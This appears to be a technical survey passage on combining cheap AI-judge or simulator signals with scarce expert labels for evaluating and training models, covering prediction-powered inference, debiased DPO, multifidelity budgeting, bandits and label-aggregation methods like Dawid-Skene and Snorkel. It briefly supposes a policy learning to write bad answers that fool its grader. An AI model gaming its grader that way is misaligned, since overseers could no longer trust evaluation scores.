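With unlimited cheap labels, the best unbiased correction makes each expert label worth 1 / (1 − ρ²) expert labels used alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the expert label. In the example, ρ² is 0.495, so the factor is 1.98. Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can exceed this factor, and that it is at most two if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges.

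A judge that is as accurate as a strong model makes as many mistakes as the model does, and its usefulness depends on how many of those mistakes they share. Suppose the model and the judge each answer 90 of 100 two-choice questions correctly. The judge grades the model by checking whether their answers match, so it misgrades the model on the ten questions that the judge itself gets wrong. If the model was right on all ten, the judge rejects ten good answers and catches every bad one. Then ρ² is 0.44 and each expert label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the model was wrong on five of the ten, the judge accepts those five bad answers. Then ρ² falls to 0.20 and the factor to 1.25, although the judge still grades 90% of the answers correctly.

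The theorem assumes that the experts and the judge give scores of 0 or 1, that the expert labels are correct and come from a random sample, and that the estimate must be unbiased. A slightly weaker version covers judges that give continuous scores. The limit does not apply when the judge is much better than the model, as in the worked example, where the grader is right on 85% of answers and the model on only 50%. The factor of 1.98 there is close to two by coincidence, and would be 5.3 if u and v were both 0.05. In experiments on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of knowledge) and MT-Bench (a set of conversational tasks), Dorner and colleagues found savings above a factor of two only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

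Skipping the expert labels is riskiest in the same situation, because a weaker judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 two-answer questions. Model A is right on those 80 and five more, and model B on the 80 and ten more. A repeats 15 of the judge's 20 mistakes and B repeats 10, so the judge scores A at 95% and B at 90%, when the true scores are 85% and 90%. Dorner and colleagues produced such a reversal by using GPT-4, which had 84% accuracy on MMLU, to rank Claude Sonnet and artificial variants made by correcting some of Sonnet's wrong answers. A reversal is possible even if the judge agrees with the truth equally often for every model, since a judge that agrees with the truth on 85% of a model's answers can overstate or understate its score by up to 15 points.

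### Correcting a preference loss

The same subtraction works for a training loss. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply it to *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO gives each response an implied reward:

implied reward = β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

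The number β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the starting model. DPO puts these rewards into the usual formula for the probability of a choice between two responses, then trains the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If an AI judge made the choices, the policy also learns the judge's biases.

Xia and colleagues' debiased version, DDPO, needs both a human label and an AI label for every pair in the expert set. Its loss is

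average loss with AI labels on the N pairs − average of w × (loss with AI label − loss with human label) on the n pairs

Without the weight w, this is prediction-powered inference with λ = 1, applied to the loss. The weight corrects for human-labelled responses that came from a different model than the AI-labelled ones, as they do in a public dataset. It equals the pair's probability under the model that wrote the AI-labelled responses, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the human-labelled ones. Pairs that are rare in the human-labelled data but common in the AI-labelled data therefore count for more.

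These weights can become extreme for long texts. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each successive token, a word or part of a word. If one model gives every token a probability 2% higher than the other does, the weight for two responses of 200 tokens each is 1.02 to the power of 400, or about 2,750. If every probability is 2% lower, the weight is about 0.0003. An average over a few hundred pairs could then depend almost entirely on one or two of them. DDPO's theoretical guarantee does not help much here, because it contains a factor 1/ε, where ε is a lower limit on the weights. A weight of 0.0003 makes that factor more than 3,000.

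In their main tests, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels at random and restored the true labels on a random fifth of the pairs. The table shows the share of comparisons that each policy won against the starting model for film reviews and against a reference text from the dataset for the other tasks. In the last row, a weaker AI model supplied the cheap labels and a stronger one stood in for the human.

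| Task (least random setting for summaries and dialogue) | DPO on mixed labels | DDPO | DPO on all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, 40% flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, 40% flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, 40% flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from a weaker AI model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

On dialogue, DDPO closed 92% of the gap between training on mixed labels and training on true labels when the label errors were random flips, but only 60% when they came from the weaker AI model, which agreed with the stronger one on 62% of pairs. Case-dependent errors seem harder to correct here too. In the main tests, the human-labelled pairs were a random subset of the same data, so the correct weights were all 1 and the experiments hardly tested the weighting.

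The comparison also lacks a policy trained on the human labels alone. With 40% random flips, cheap labels are nearly worthless, since ρ² is 0.04. When estimating a simple average with four times as many cheap labels as human ones, the fully corrected estimate would have about 85% more variance than an estimate from the human labels alone. DDPO may therefore have won because it handled the human labels better than the mixed baseline did, and the cheap labels may have added little.

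Xia and colleagues' second method, DIPO, drops the assumption that preferences follow from a difference in rewards. It directly estimates how often humans would prefer the policy's responses to the starting model's, and subtracts the AI judge's weighted bias from that estimate. The weights now depend on the policy, so they change as it trains. DIPO clips them to a fixed range, which controls extreme weights but can bring back some bias. Xia and colleagues prove that DIPO makes the best possible use of the data if the judge's error vanishes as the data grow, a condition that a judge with a lasting bias does not meet.

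On summaries with random flips, DIPO won 71.7% of comparisons, against 66.2% for its uncorrected counterpart and 73.1% for Sampled IPO, another uncorrected method. A variant gives the human labels extra weight by combining the debiased estimate and a human-only estimate in equal parts, which corresponds to λ = 0.5. It won 77.6%, which suggests that λ = 1 gave the cheap labels too much weight.

### Accepting some bias

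Training does not have to fix λ in advance. At each step it computes a gradient, the list of parameter changes that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the model the opposite way. PP-SSL, a 2025 method by Shoham and colleagues that Frankel and colleagues describe, corrects this gradient:

gradient = G_expert + λ × (G_many − G_few)

G_expert is the average gradient on the expert-labelled cases, using the expert labels. G_few is the average gradient on the same cases using cheap labels, and G_many is the average gradient on the other cases using cheap labels. PP-SSL adjusts λ during training to keep the gradient's variance low, and the gradient stays unbiased.

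*ABC-Align* gives up that guarantee. Its gradient has two weights, a and b:

gradient = a × G_expert + b × G_many + (1 − a − b) × G_few

Setting a = 1 gives PP-SSL with λ = b, and setting a = 0 and b = 1 trains on cheap labels only. The expected squared error of the gradient is

(1 − a)²B² + [(1 − a − b)²σ_f² + a²σ² + 2a(1 − a − b)C] / n + b²σ_f² / N

B is the size of the cheap gradient's bias, σ² and σ_f² are the variances of the expert and cheap gradients for a single case, and C is their covariance. The first term is the squared bias, which depends only on a, and the rest is the variance.

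If a = 1, the bias disappears, but the variance cannot fall below S/n, where S = σ² − C²/σ_f². No number of cheap labels lowers this floor, which is the same limit that kept the worked example at 396 expert labels. With very large N, the weights that minimise the total error are

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

b = (1 − a) + a × C/σ_f²

Substituting them into the gradient gives the best mix as a times the tuned unbiased gradient plus 1 − a times the cheap gradient. The cheap labels get more weight when their bias is small or the expert set is small.

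The same formulas apply to the share of good answers. There B is 0.05 and S/n is 0.126 / 200, or 0.00063, so a is about 0.80. On average the mix gives 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.51. This adds a bias of 0.01 but shrinks the standard error, so the typical total error falls from 0.025 to 0.022. Matching that with expert labels alone would take 496 of them, about 2.5 times the 200 the developer has.

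Frankel and colleagues argue that this escapes the factor-of-two limit because the theorem covers only unbiased methods. But the calculation assumes that the developer knows the size of the bias. A developer who also knew its direction could subtract 0.05 and would not need a mix. In practice, the developer has to estimate the bias from the expert set, where the average gap of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.027 and a 95% interval from about zero to 0.10.

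Using the estimated gap in the formula for a gives a typical error of about 0.028, under a normal approximation with very large N. This is worse than the 0.025 of the unbiased estimate. If the true bias were only 0.01, the same procedure would give an error of about 0.018, which expert labels alone would match only with a set more than three times as large. Accepting bias can therefore beat the limit when the cheap signal's bias is small, but 200 expert labels cannot reliably show whether it is.

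The remaining bias also matters more in evaluation than in training, where a policy can still improve with a slightly wrong gradient. Dorner and colleagues show that an evaluation with enough data will rank models correctly if the bias in every model's estimate is less than half the smallest difference between any two models. A bias of 1 point is therefore too large to guarantee the correct order of two models 2 points apart.

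*ABC-Align* adjusts a and b as training proceeds. PP-SSL can tune λ by making the squared length of the gradient small, because for an unbiased gradient this is the same as reducing the variance. With a below 1, a bias that points against the true gradient would also shorten it and look like an improvement. *ABC-Align* corrects for this in three steps:

1. Split the expert-labelled batch into two halves and compute the expert and cheap gradients on each.
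2. Compare the expert gradient from one half with the gap between expert and cheap gradients from the other. Because the halves are independent, their chance errors cancel on average, and the result estimates how far the bias has changed the squared length.
3. Subtract this effect from the squared length, then move a and b slightly in the direction that reduces what remains.

Frankel and colleagues prove that the average extra error over the best fixed pair of weights shrinks as one over the square root of the number of steps. The proof assumes new expert-labelled cases at every step. In their synthetic experiment, training ran for 2,000 steps on only 50 expert-labelled pairs, so it reused the same chance errors.

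The main experiment on reward models used about 80,000 preference pairs and trained only the final scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter language model. With expert labels on 1% of the pairs and 20% of the cheap labels flipped at random, *ABC-Align* predicted 77% of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for the expert labels alone. Random flips favour methods that rely on cheap labels, because uniform noise preserves the order of the responses and accuracy depends only on that order.

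Frankel and colleagues also took cheap labels from real scoring models and tested DPO on about 60,000 pairs with 10% of the cheap labels flipped. The table shows accuracy on held-out preferences.

| Task and source of cheap labels | Expert labels only | Labels pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, scorer with 82% agreement | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Reward model, scorer with 74% agreement | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
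| Reward model, scorer with 66% agreement | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Reward model, untrained scorer with 50% agreement | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| DPO, 5% expert labels | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| DPO, 30% expert labels | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The reward-model rows all use expert labels on 5% of the pairs. *ABC-Align* does best in every row, and in DPO it did better with 5% expert labels than training on expert labels alone did with 30%.

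The result for the untrained scorer is hard to explain. Its labels agree with people no more often than chance, yet *ABC-Align* gained 5 points over the expert labels alone. By Frankel and colleagues' theory, the method should perform roughly as well as the expert labels alone when the other source is uninformative. Some of the gain may come from another effect of mixing the gradients, such as less overfitting to the small expert set, which could also contribute to the gains in the other rows. In a separate test with 5% expert labels and 10% flips, *ABC-Align* reached about 68%, well below the 77% it reached with fewer expert labels and more flips. The main text gives no reason for the difference.

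For reinforcement learning, Frankel and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization on school mathematics problems. An automatic answer check replaced the expert, and a reward model supplied the cheap signal. The outputs change as the policy learns, so the best weights change too. The method therefore re-estimates B, S and the other quantities from each batch and uses them to compute a and b. It also computes advantages separately for each reward source before mixing the gradients, because dividing by a group's standard deviation after mixing would give a different result.

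With trusted rewards on 5% of the problems, the trained policy solved 72.1% of held-out problems, and with 30% it solved 75.2%. PP-SSL scored 1.5 to 2 points lower. The trusted reward was an exact check, so the experiment does not show how well the method works when experts disagree.

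## Multifidelity methods and how to divide a budget

The methods so far take the numbers of cheap and expert labels as given, but a developer with a fixed budget can choose how many of each to buy. Engineers face the same choice with computer simulations. To study turbulent flow, they can run a simulation that resolves every eddy, or a much faster one that averages the flow over time. Both estimate the same quantity, and engineers say that the more accurate simulation has higher *fidelity*. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) reviews *multifidelity* methods, which use fast simulations to save time and enough runs of the accurate one to keep the result reliable. It suggests that many of these methods could extend to other sources of information, including expert opinion. For an AI developer,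 the grader is the low-fidelity source and the expert is the high-fidelity one.

### Scaling the cheap output and learning the discrepancy

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, combined a few runs of a slow, detailed program with many runs of a simpler version. Their example was an oil reservoir simulator. Researchers still use their model, for instance in *Bayesian Emulation of Multi-fidelity Earth System Modelling Using Hierarchical Gaussian Processes* (2026). With two versions of a program, it is

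accurate output = s × cheap output + δ

The scaling factor s is a single number, while the discrepancy δ varies with the inputs. If an expert's mark rises by 0.9 points for each extra point from the grader, s is 0.9, and δ covers whatever the scaling misses, such as the grader's tendency to score long answers too high. This model predicts a separate gap between grader and expert for every case, whereas the subtraction in the previous section needed only the average gap.

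Learning δ from a few expert labels requires assuming that similar cases have similar discrepancies. A *Gaussian process* expresses this assumption by treating the values of an unknown function as jointly normal, with higher correlations between more similar inputs. Kennedy and O'Hagan used one Gaussian process for the cheap output and another for the discrepancy. *Fixed-budget optimal designs for multi-fidelity computer experiments* (2024) explains that the two processes are independent, and that researchers usually estimate the model's parameters by maximum likelihood or Bayesian methods.

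Suppose that discrepancies average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The grader gives an answer 80 points, so scaling predicts an expert mark of 72, but the expert gives 64, a discrepancy of −8. The grader gives 90 to a second, similar answer, whose discrepancy has a correlation of 0.8 with the first. Scaling alone predicts an expert mark of 81. The model also predicts a discrepancy of 0.8 × (−8) = −6.4, which lowers the predicted mark to 74.6, with a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 6. A third answer also gets 90 from the grader but has little in common with the first, and the correlation is only 0.1. Its predicted mark is 80.2, with a standard deviation of almost 10, so the expert's label for the first answer barely improves this prediction.

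This lets the model handle case-dependent noise if it measures similarity well. For an oil reservoir, similarity can be the distance between a few numerical settings. But two written answers can differ by only one word when one is right and the other wrong, so a developer needs a measure that reflects the grader's mistakes as well as the wording.

The single scaling factor is another restriction, and *Recursive co-kriging model for Design of Computer experiments* (2012) lets it vary with the input. *A graphical multi-fidelity Gaussian process model* (2021) points out that the original model also requires a single ranking of the sources from least to most accurate. An AI judge that checks facts well and a program that checks format well can't be ranked this way.

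### Dividing a budget between grader and experts

A developer who wants only an average, such as the share of good answers, does not need to predict every case. Multifidelity Monte Carlo estimates the average in the same way as the tuned version of prediction-powered inference, except that the grader's overall average covers all m of its verdicts, including those on the n expert cases. With the best λ, the variance of the estimate is

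σ² × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/m]

where σ² is the variance of a single expert label and ρ is the correlation between expert label and verdict. The first term comes from variation that the grader cannot predict, and only more expert labels reduce it. The second term comes from variation that the grader can predict, and more verdicts reduce it.

Let an expert label cost w times as much as a verdict. One more expert label lowers the expression in brackets by about (1 − ρ²)/n². The same money buys w more verdicts, which lower it by about w × ρ²/m². If one of these reductions were larger, the developer could improve the estimate by moving money towards it, so at the best division they are equal. *Recursive rounding of sample size estimation for multi-fidelity Monte Carlo* (2026) calls this the equal-marginal-efficiency principle. Solving for the number of verdicts per expert label gives

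m/n = √(w × ρ² / (1 − ρ²))

In the worked example, ρ² is about 0.495. If an expert label costs 100 times as much as a verdict, the best ratio of verdicts to expert labels is √(100 × 0.98), or about 10. A budget worth 200 expert labels buys about 182 expert labels and 1,800 verdicts. The standard error is 0.028, compared with 0.035 if the developer spends the whole budget on expert labels. The table shows the same calculation for other prices.

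| Cost of an expert label, in verdicts | Expert labels bought | Verdicts bought | Standard error | Expert labels needed alone for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 152 | 477 | 0.033 | 230 |
| 100 | 182 | 1,800 | 0.028 | 328 |
| 1,000 | 194 | 6,070 | 0.026 | 372 |
| 10,000 | 198 | 19,600 | 0.025 | 388 |

Even when verdicts are very cheap, almost all of the money should go to experts. In the row for a cost ratio of 100, the expert term of the variance is ten times the verdict term, so unlimited free verdicts would lower the standard error only from 0.028 to 0.026. The developer in the previous section had 200 expert labels and 10,000 further verdicts. At this price, they cost as much as 302 expert labels and gave as precise an estimate as 389. The same money would have bought about 275 expert labels and 2,720 verdicts, which would have given as precise an estimate as 495 expert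 labels.

A grader also has to be cheap enough to justify its correlation. Peherstorfer and colleagues give the condition for the combination to beat expert labels alone at the same cost:

√(1 − ρ²) + √(ρ²/w) < 1

With ρ² at 0.495, verdicts are worth buying only if an expert label costs at least six times as much as a verdict. With a correlation of only 0.2, the label has to cost about 98 times as much, and even free verdicts would help only as much as 4% more expert labels. *Multifidelity linear regression for scientific machine learning from scarce data* (2024) reports successful engineering uses of cheap models with a correlation as low as 0.38. By the same condition, a model with that correlation is worth using once the accurate one costs about 26 times as much.

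Developers rarely know ρ and have to estimate it from a pilot sample, but the standard error is not very sensitive to how they divide the budget. If the developer in the example thought that ρ² was 0.8, they would buy twice as many verdicts per expert label as they should, and if they thought it was 0.2, half as many. In either case the standard error would still be about 0.028, as long as they chose λ from the final data.

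*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar square-root rule for evaluating language models. Its judge, GPT-4.1 nano, was about 16 times cheaper than GPT-5, which stood in for the expert. The best share of cases to send to GPT-5 was about 17%. The experiments sent only 5% and still ranked models with 94% accuracy, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything with GPT-5. The rule also calls for more expert labels when the developer compares more models, because they can all share one calibration of the judge.

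The same approach extends to estimates with many components, such as gradients. For these, *Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimator for High-Dimensional Quantities of Interest* (2026) replaces ρ² with an effective correlation and keeps the form of the rule. The rule minimises the error of one estimate, but it does not account for how much a model learns from each label. Mallen and Belrose tested this in budget experiments on language models.

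### Discarding options with cheap trials

Often a developer wants to find the best of several options and does not need a precise estimate for each. In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a row of slot machines, a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. Kandasamy, Dasarathy and colleagues (2016), in *The Multi-fidelity Multi-armed Bandit*, added cheap trials whose average reward can differ from the true average by up to a known amount, ζ. Their algorithm computes an upper limit on each option's true average:

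upper limit = observed average + allowance for chance error + ζ

Costly trials give each option a second upper limit, in which ζ is zero, and the algorithm uses the lower of the two. It always tries the option with the highest limit next, so an option with a low limit gets no more trials unless the other limits fall below it.

Suppose a developer has five versions of a model and wants the one with the highest share of good answers. For each version, the share of answers the grader calls good is within 0.10 of the share experts would call good. Each expert label costs as much as 100 grader verdicts. The developer starts with 1,000 verdicts per version, which requires an allowance of about 0.03 for chance error.

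| Version | Grader's share | Upper limit from grader | Experts' share (200 labels) | Final upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.68 | – | 0.68 |
| D | 0.48 | 0.61 | – | 0.61 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.53 | – | 0.53 |

Version A has the highest limit, so the experts judge it first. With 200 expert labels the allowance is 0.07, and A's limit falls to 0.71. B now has the highest limit, so the experts judge it next and find it better than A. C, D and E have lower limits than A and B, so the experts don't judge them. The developer has used the equivalent of 450 expert labels, while 200 expert labels on every version would have required 1,000.

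The full algorithm also has a rule for when to stop using the grader on an option. For normally distributed errors, it moves to costly trials once the allowance for chance error falls to ζ × √(1/w), which is 0.01 in this example. It would therefore collect more verdicts on A and B than the developer did here. Kandasamy and colleagues proved that its losses are at most a constant factor worse than those of a standard algorithm that uses only costly trials, and much smaller when the cheap trials can rule out most options. In simulations with up to 500 options, it used only cheap trials on most of the poor ones. *Multi-fidelity Gaussian Process Bandit Optimisation* (2016) extends the approach to continuous choices such as training settings, where training on a small part of the data serves as the cheap trial.

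Cheap trials help little when two versions are close. A and B differ by 6 points on the expert labels, and the grader may be wrong by as much as 10, so in this framework more grader verdicts cannot separate them. The gap would reach two standard errors only with about 490 expert labels on each version. A developer could reduce that number by using the grader as a control variate, which requires no bound on the grader's error.

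### Reinforcement learning with cheap and costly environments

A policy can also be trained in several simulators. In an early method by Cutler and colleagues, training usually starts in the least accurate simulator and moves to more accurate ones depending on how uncertain the current estimates are. In 2024, Khairy and Balaprakash instead used the faster, less accurate simulator as a control variate for returns, the total rewards that follow an action. Their method works in problems small enough to list every state.

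Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, applied control variates to the policy gradient, the change in the policy's parameters that raises expected reward fastest. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the policy for a few episodes in the accurate environment.
2. Repeat each episode in the cheap simulator, with the same starting state and the same random numbers for choosing actions.
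3. Run many more independent episodes in the cheap simulator to estimate its average.
4. Correct the result from the accurate episodes by λ times the difference between that average and the result from the paired cheap episodes.

The pairing in the second step creates the correlation. As before, the best λ multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², and the low-fidelity simulator's bias cancels.

The researchers tested the method on three simulated robots, changing gravity or friction to create 15 high-fidelity environments. Each update used 100 steps of high-fidelity data and up to 100 times as much low-fidelity data. For two of the robots, low-fidelity data tended to help or do no harm, and the method improved on using high-fidelity data alone in all eight settings with small or moderate changes. When gravity or friction was five times the original, the correlation dropped sharply and the gain disappeared.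 For the third robot, low-fidelity data tended to do harm, and the method generally did about as well as using high-fidelity data alone.

Liu, Neary and colleagues also reversed the reward in the low-fidelity simulator, so that it rewarded what the accurate environment punished. The method still worked because a strong negative correlation is as informative as an equally strong positive one, and λ changes sign. A policy trained only on the reversed reward would learn the wrong behaviour.

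In *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Versions without safeguards increased the variance in most updates, sometimes more than a thousandfold, because they estimated λ from too little data. The researchers therefore restarted the paired low-fidelity runs frequently from states recorded in the accurate environment, which kept them correlated with the accurate runs but could introduce some bias. They also set λ to zero unless the data showed a clear correlation and the correction reduced the variance in the sample.

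The budget-aware version estimates ρ as training proceeds and applies the square-root rule before every round of data collection. When the rule no longer calls for extra low-fidelity data, the method keeps collecting paired runs to detect any recovery in the correlation. In tests where a high-fidelity sample used 10 times as much of the budget as a low-fidelity one, it outperformed training on high-fidelity data alone in all 16 combinations of task and data budget. A version with a fixed ratio of low- to high-fidelity data outperformed that baseline in 14 combinations and showed no clear difference in the other two. However, methods that trained directly on low-fidelity data gained more on tasks where simulator-trained policies transferred well.

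The gains were largest on the hardest task, making a simulated humanoid walk over rough ground. At the three smallest budgets, the fixed-ratio version matched or exceeded the average return of ordinary training that used 16 times as much accurate data. Variance reduction alone would explain this only if ρ were about 0.97. Another likely reason is that ordinary training nearly stopped working at the smallest budgets, so a moderate reduction in noise could make a large difference.

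The researchers then trained a real robot arm to pick up a cube, using four real episodes per update and 320 in each training run. The starting policy, trained in simulation, succeeded 40% of the time. Training on real episodes alone raised this to 55%, and adding simulation as a control variate raised it to 91.7%. Each method had only three runs, but the worst run with the control variate reached 90% and the best run without it reached 70%.

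### Replacing simulators with judges

Pairing is simpler with judges than with simulators. Two runs of a robot drift apart even if they start from the same state, whereas a grader and an expert can judge exactly the same answer. The remaining difficulty is that their correlation depends on the answers, and training changes those. In the worked example, ρ² changes as follows:

| Policy | Share of good answers | u | v | ρ² | Value of each expert label with unlimited verdicts | Best number of verdicts per expert label (w = 100) |
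|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.495 | 1.98 | 9.9 |
| Better, same error rates | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.313 | 1.45 | 6.7 |
| Better, but its bad answers often fool the grader | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.072 | 1.08 | 2.8 |

The correlation falls even if the grader's error rates stay the same, because a better policy leaves fewer bad answers to detect. If the policy also learns to write bad answers that the grader accepts, the grader becomes almost useless as a control variate. In the last row, a developer who kept the original λ of 0.71 would get an estimate with about 20% more variance than one from the expert labels alone. The estimate would still be unbiased, but the developer needs fresh expert labels to update λ. The checks that Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues used would suit this situation, since they stop using the grader when the evidence for it is weak.

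The bandit method transfers less well because it needs a bound on the grader's error. Some simplified simulations come with error bounds, but AI judges and crowd workers do not. An expert set can show that the grader was within 10 points on the versions experts have judged, but a new version may contain a different kind of mistake. A very cautious bound would make the method useless. One AI grader described earlier marked student projects 48 points too low on average, and with a bound of 48 points out of 100, the developer in the example could not have discarded any version.

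*Beyond Static Bias* (2026) studies bandits in which the cheap source's bias changes over time. In one experiment, the options are different ways of prompting a model, a weak AI judge is the cheap source, and a verifier is the costly one. The simulated judge starts biased and improves but remains imperfect. Training can also make a judge worse, as in the last row of the table above.

If the assumed bound is too small, the method can permanently discard the best option. Suppose that experts would approve 75% of version C's answers, so the grader's 55% is 20 points too low, when the assumed bound was 10. C is then the best of the five versions, but its upper limit is still 0.68, so the method discards it before any expert sees its answers. A developer can guard against this by getting a few expert labels for every version before discarding any. With 30 labels on version C, an error of 20 points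 would be about two and a half standard errors, enough to cast doubt on the bound.

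## Combining several weak label sources

Developers often have several cheap signals for the same cases, such as three AI judges or a dozen crowd workers, and the signals disagree. A majority vote gives an inaccurate judge as much influence as an accurate one. Weighting the votes by accuracy would be better, but this requires knowing how accurate each judge is. Without expert labels, a developer can estimate this from how often the judges agree with one another, as long as they make their mistakes independently.

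### Estimating error rates without the truth

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true answer may be unavailable. The crowdsourcing company Toloka still offers their method in its software. It alternates between guessing the true labels and estimating the error rates:

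1. Guess the true label of every case, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and count how often each source errs on good cases and on bad ones. This gives a v and a u for each source.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each case is good, given the votes it received.
4. Return to step 2, now counting a case with a probability of 0.7 as 0.7 of a good case and 0.3 of a bad one. Stop when the rates no longer change.

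Suppose graders A, B and C judge 1,000 answers, half of them good. A errs on 20% of answers, B on 30% and C on 40%, with the same rates for good and bad answers, and their errors are independent. On average, the votes divide as follows:

| Votes of A, B and C | Answers | Majority | Final probability of being good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 180 | Good | 0.93 |
| Yes, yes, no | 130 | Good | 0.86 |
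| Yes, no, yes | 100 | Good | 0.72 |
| Yes, no, no | 90 | Bad | 0.53 |
| No, yes, yes | 90 | Good | 0.47 |
| No, yes, no | 100 | Bad | 0.28 |
| No, no, yes | 130 | Bad | 0.14 |
| No, no, no | 180 | Bad | 0.07 |

The majority called 500 answers good. Grader A rejected 90 of these, B 100 and C 130, so the first estimates of their error rates are 18%, 20% and 26%. These are too low because each grader's own vote helped to decide the majority. With these rates, an answer that only A accepts has a 29% chance of being good. The next round gives error rates of 22%, 25% and 33% and raises that chance to 37%. The algorithm, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", takes many more rounds to settle at the true rates of 20%, 30% and 40%.

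The final probability of 0.53 for an answer that only A accepts comes from Bayes' rule. A good answer receives these votes with probability 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.096, and a bad answer with probability 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.084. Good and bad answers are equally common, so the probability that the answer is good is 0.096 / (0.096 + 0.084) = 0.53.

The same calculation is equivalent to a weighted vote in which each grader's weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its accuracy to its error rate. The weights are 1.39 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.41 for C. A outweighs the other two together, so the weighted vote always follows A and is right on 80% of answers. A plain majority vote is right on 78.8%, slightly worse than A alone.

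B and C still help by showing which of A's verdicts are doubtful. The developer can use the probabilities in the table as the cheap signal and use an expert set to subtract its bias. With unlimited cheap labels, each expert label is worth 1.80 expert labels used alone, compared with 1.56 if the developer uses only A's verdicts.

Dawid and Skene's method needs many cases when labels have several levels. On a five-point scale, each judge has a table of 25 probabilities, and 50 cases provide an average of only two ratings per cell. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, replaces the table with five numbers per judge. Each case has a hidden quality θ, and the probability that a judge gives it a rating of k or higher is

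1 / (1 + e^−(αθ − β_k))

The number α measures how sharply the judge's ratings rise with quality, and the four thresholds β_k describe how strictly the judge uses the scale. Ahn combined the ratings of five AI judges without human labels, then compared the results with human ratings. On 1,600 news summaries, the rank correlation was 0.556 for AGORA, 0.555 for Dawid and Skene's method and 0.521 for a simple average. On random samples of 50 summaries, the figures were 0.550, 0.529 and 0.526. When Ahn chose the five judges at random from a larger pool, the advantage over a simple average was at most 0.01.

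### Recovering accuracy from agreement

Label sources can be programs as well as people or AI models. In *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), specialists write short programs called *labelling functions*. One function might mark a medical answer as bad if it names a drug without a dose, and abstain on all other answers. The functions can contradict each other, and their accuracy is not known in advance. Snorkel estimates their reliability without true labels, combines their votes and trains a model on the result. Ratner and colleagues call this approach *data programming*. If the combined votes give an answer a 53% chance of being good, its training loss can be 0.53 ℓ(1) + 0.47 ℓ(0), which does not push the model firmly towards either label.

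In a user study, specialists built models 2.8 times faster with Snorkel than with seven hours of hand labelling, and the models' predictive performance was 45.5% better on average. In tests that included work with the US Food and Drug Administration and four public datasets, models trained using Snorkel came within an average of 3.6% of the performance of models trained on large hand-labelled datasets. The approach suits tasks where specialists can write useful rules, which is easier for drug doses than for the quality of a short story.

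A short calculation shows why agreement contains information about accuracy. Write each yes as +1 and each no as −1, and write the true label in the same way. If a source has accuracy p, its vote multiplied by the true label averages p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This is 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C. A developer without the true labels cannot observe these numbers, but can multiply the votes of two sources. The average product is their *agreement score*, the share of cases on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, the scores are

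A and B: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

A and C: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12

B and C: 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08

To recover A's accuracy, the developer multiplies the two scores that involve A and divides by the score for B and C, which cancels the contributions of B and C:

(0.24 × 0.12) / 0.08 = 0.36

The square root is 0.6, which is 2 × 0.8 − 1, so A's accuracy is 0.8.

The calculation needs many cases if the sources are weak. With 1,000 cases, each agreement score has a standard error of about 0.03. If chance lowered the score for B and C from 0.08 to 0.05, the estimate of A's accuracy would rise from 0.80 to 0.88.

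The square root of 0.36 can also be −0.6, which would make A's accuracy 0.2. Sources with accuracies of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 produce the same agreement scores as A, B and C, because sources that are usually wrong agree with each other as often as sources that are usually right. Without expert labels, the developer has to assume that most sources are better than chance.

### Shared errors among AI judges

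Suppose B and C are copies of a single source with accuracy 0.7, and both reject an answer that A accepts. Counting the copies once gives a probability of 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63 that the answer is good. Counting them as two independent sources gives 0.42, so the vote wrongly goes against A.

Estimating accuracy from agreement makes the problem worse. The copies always agree, so their agreement score is 1, while each copy's score with A is 0.24. The formula gives the copies an accuracy of 1 and A an accuracy of 0.62. The developer would trust the copies completely and ignore A, the best source.

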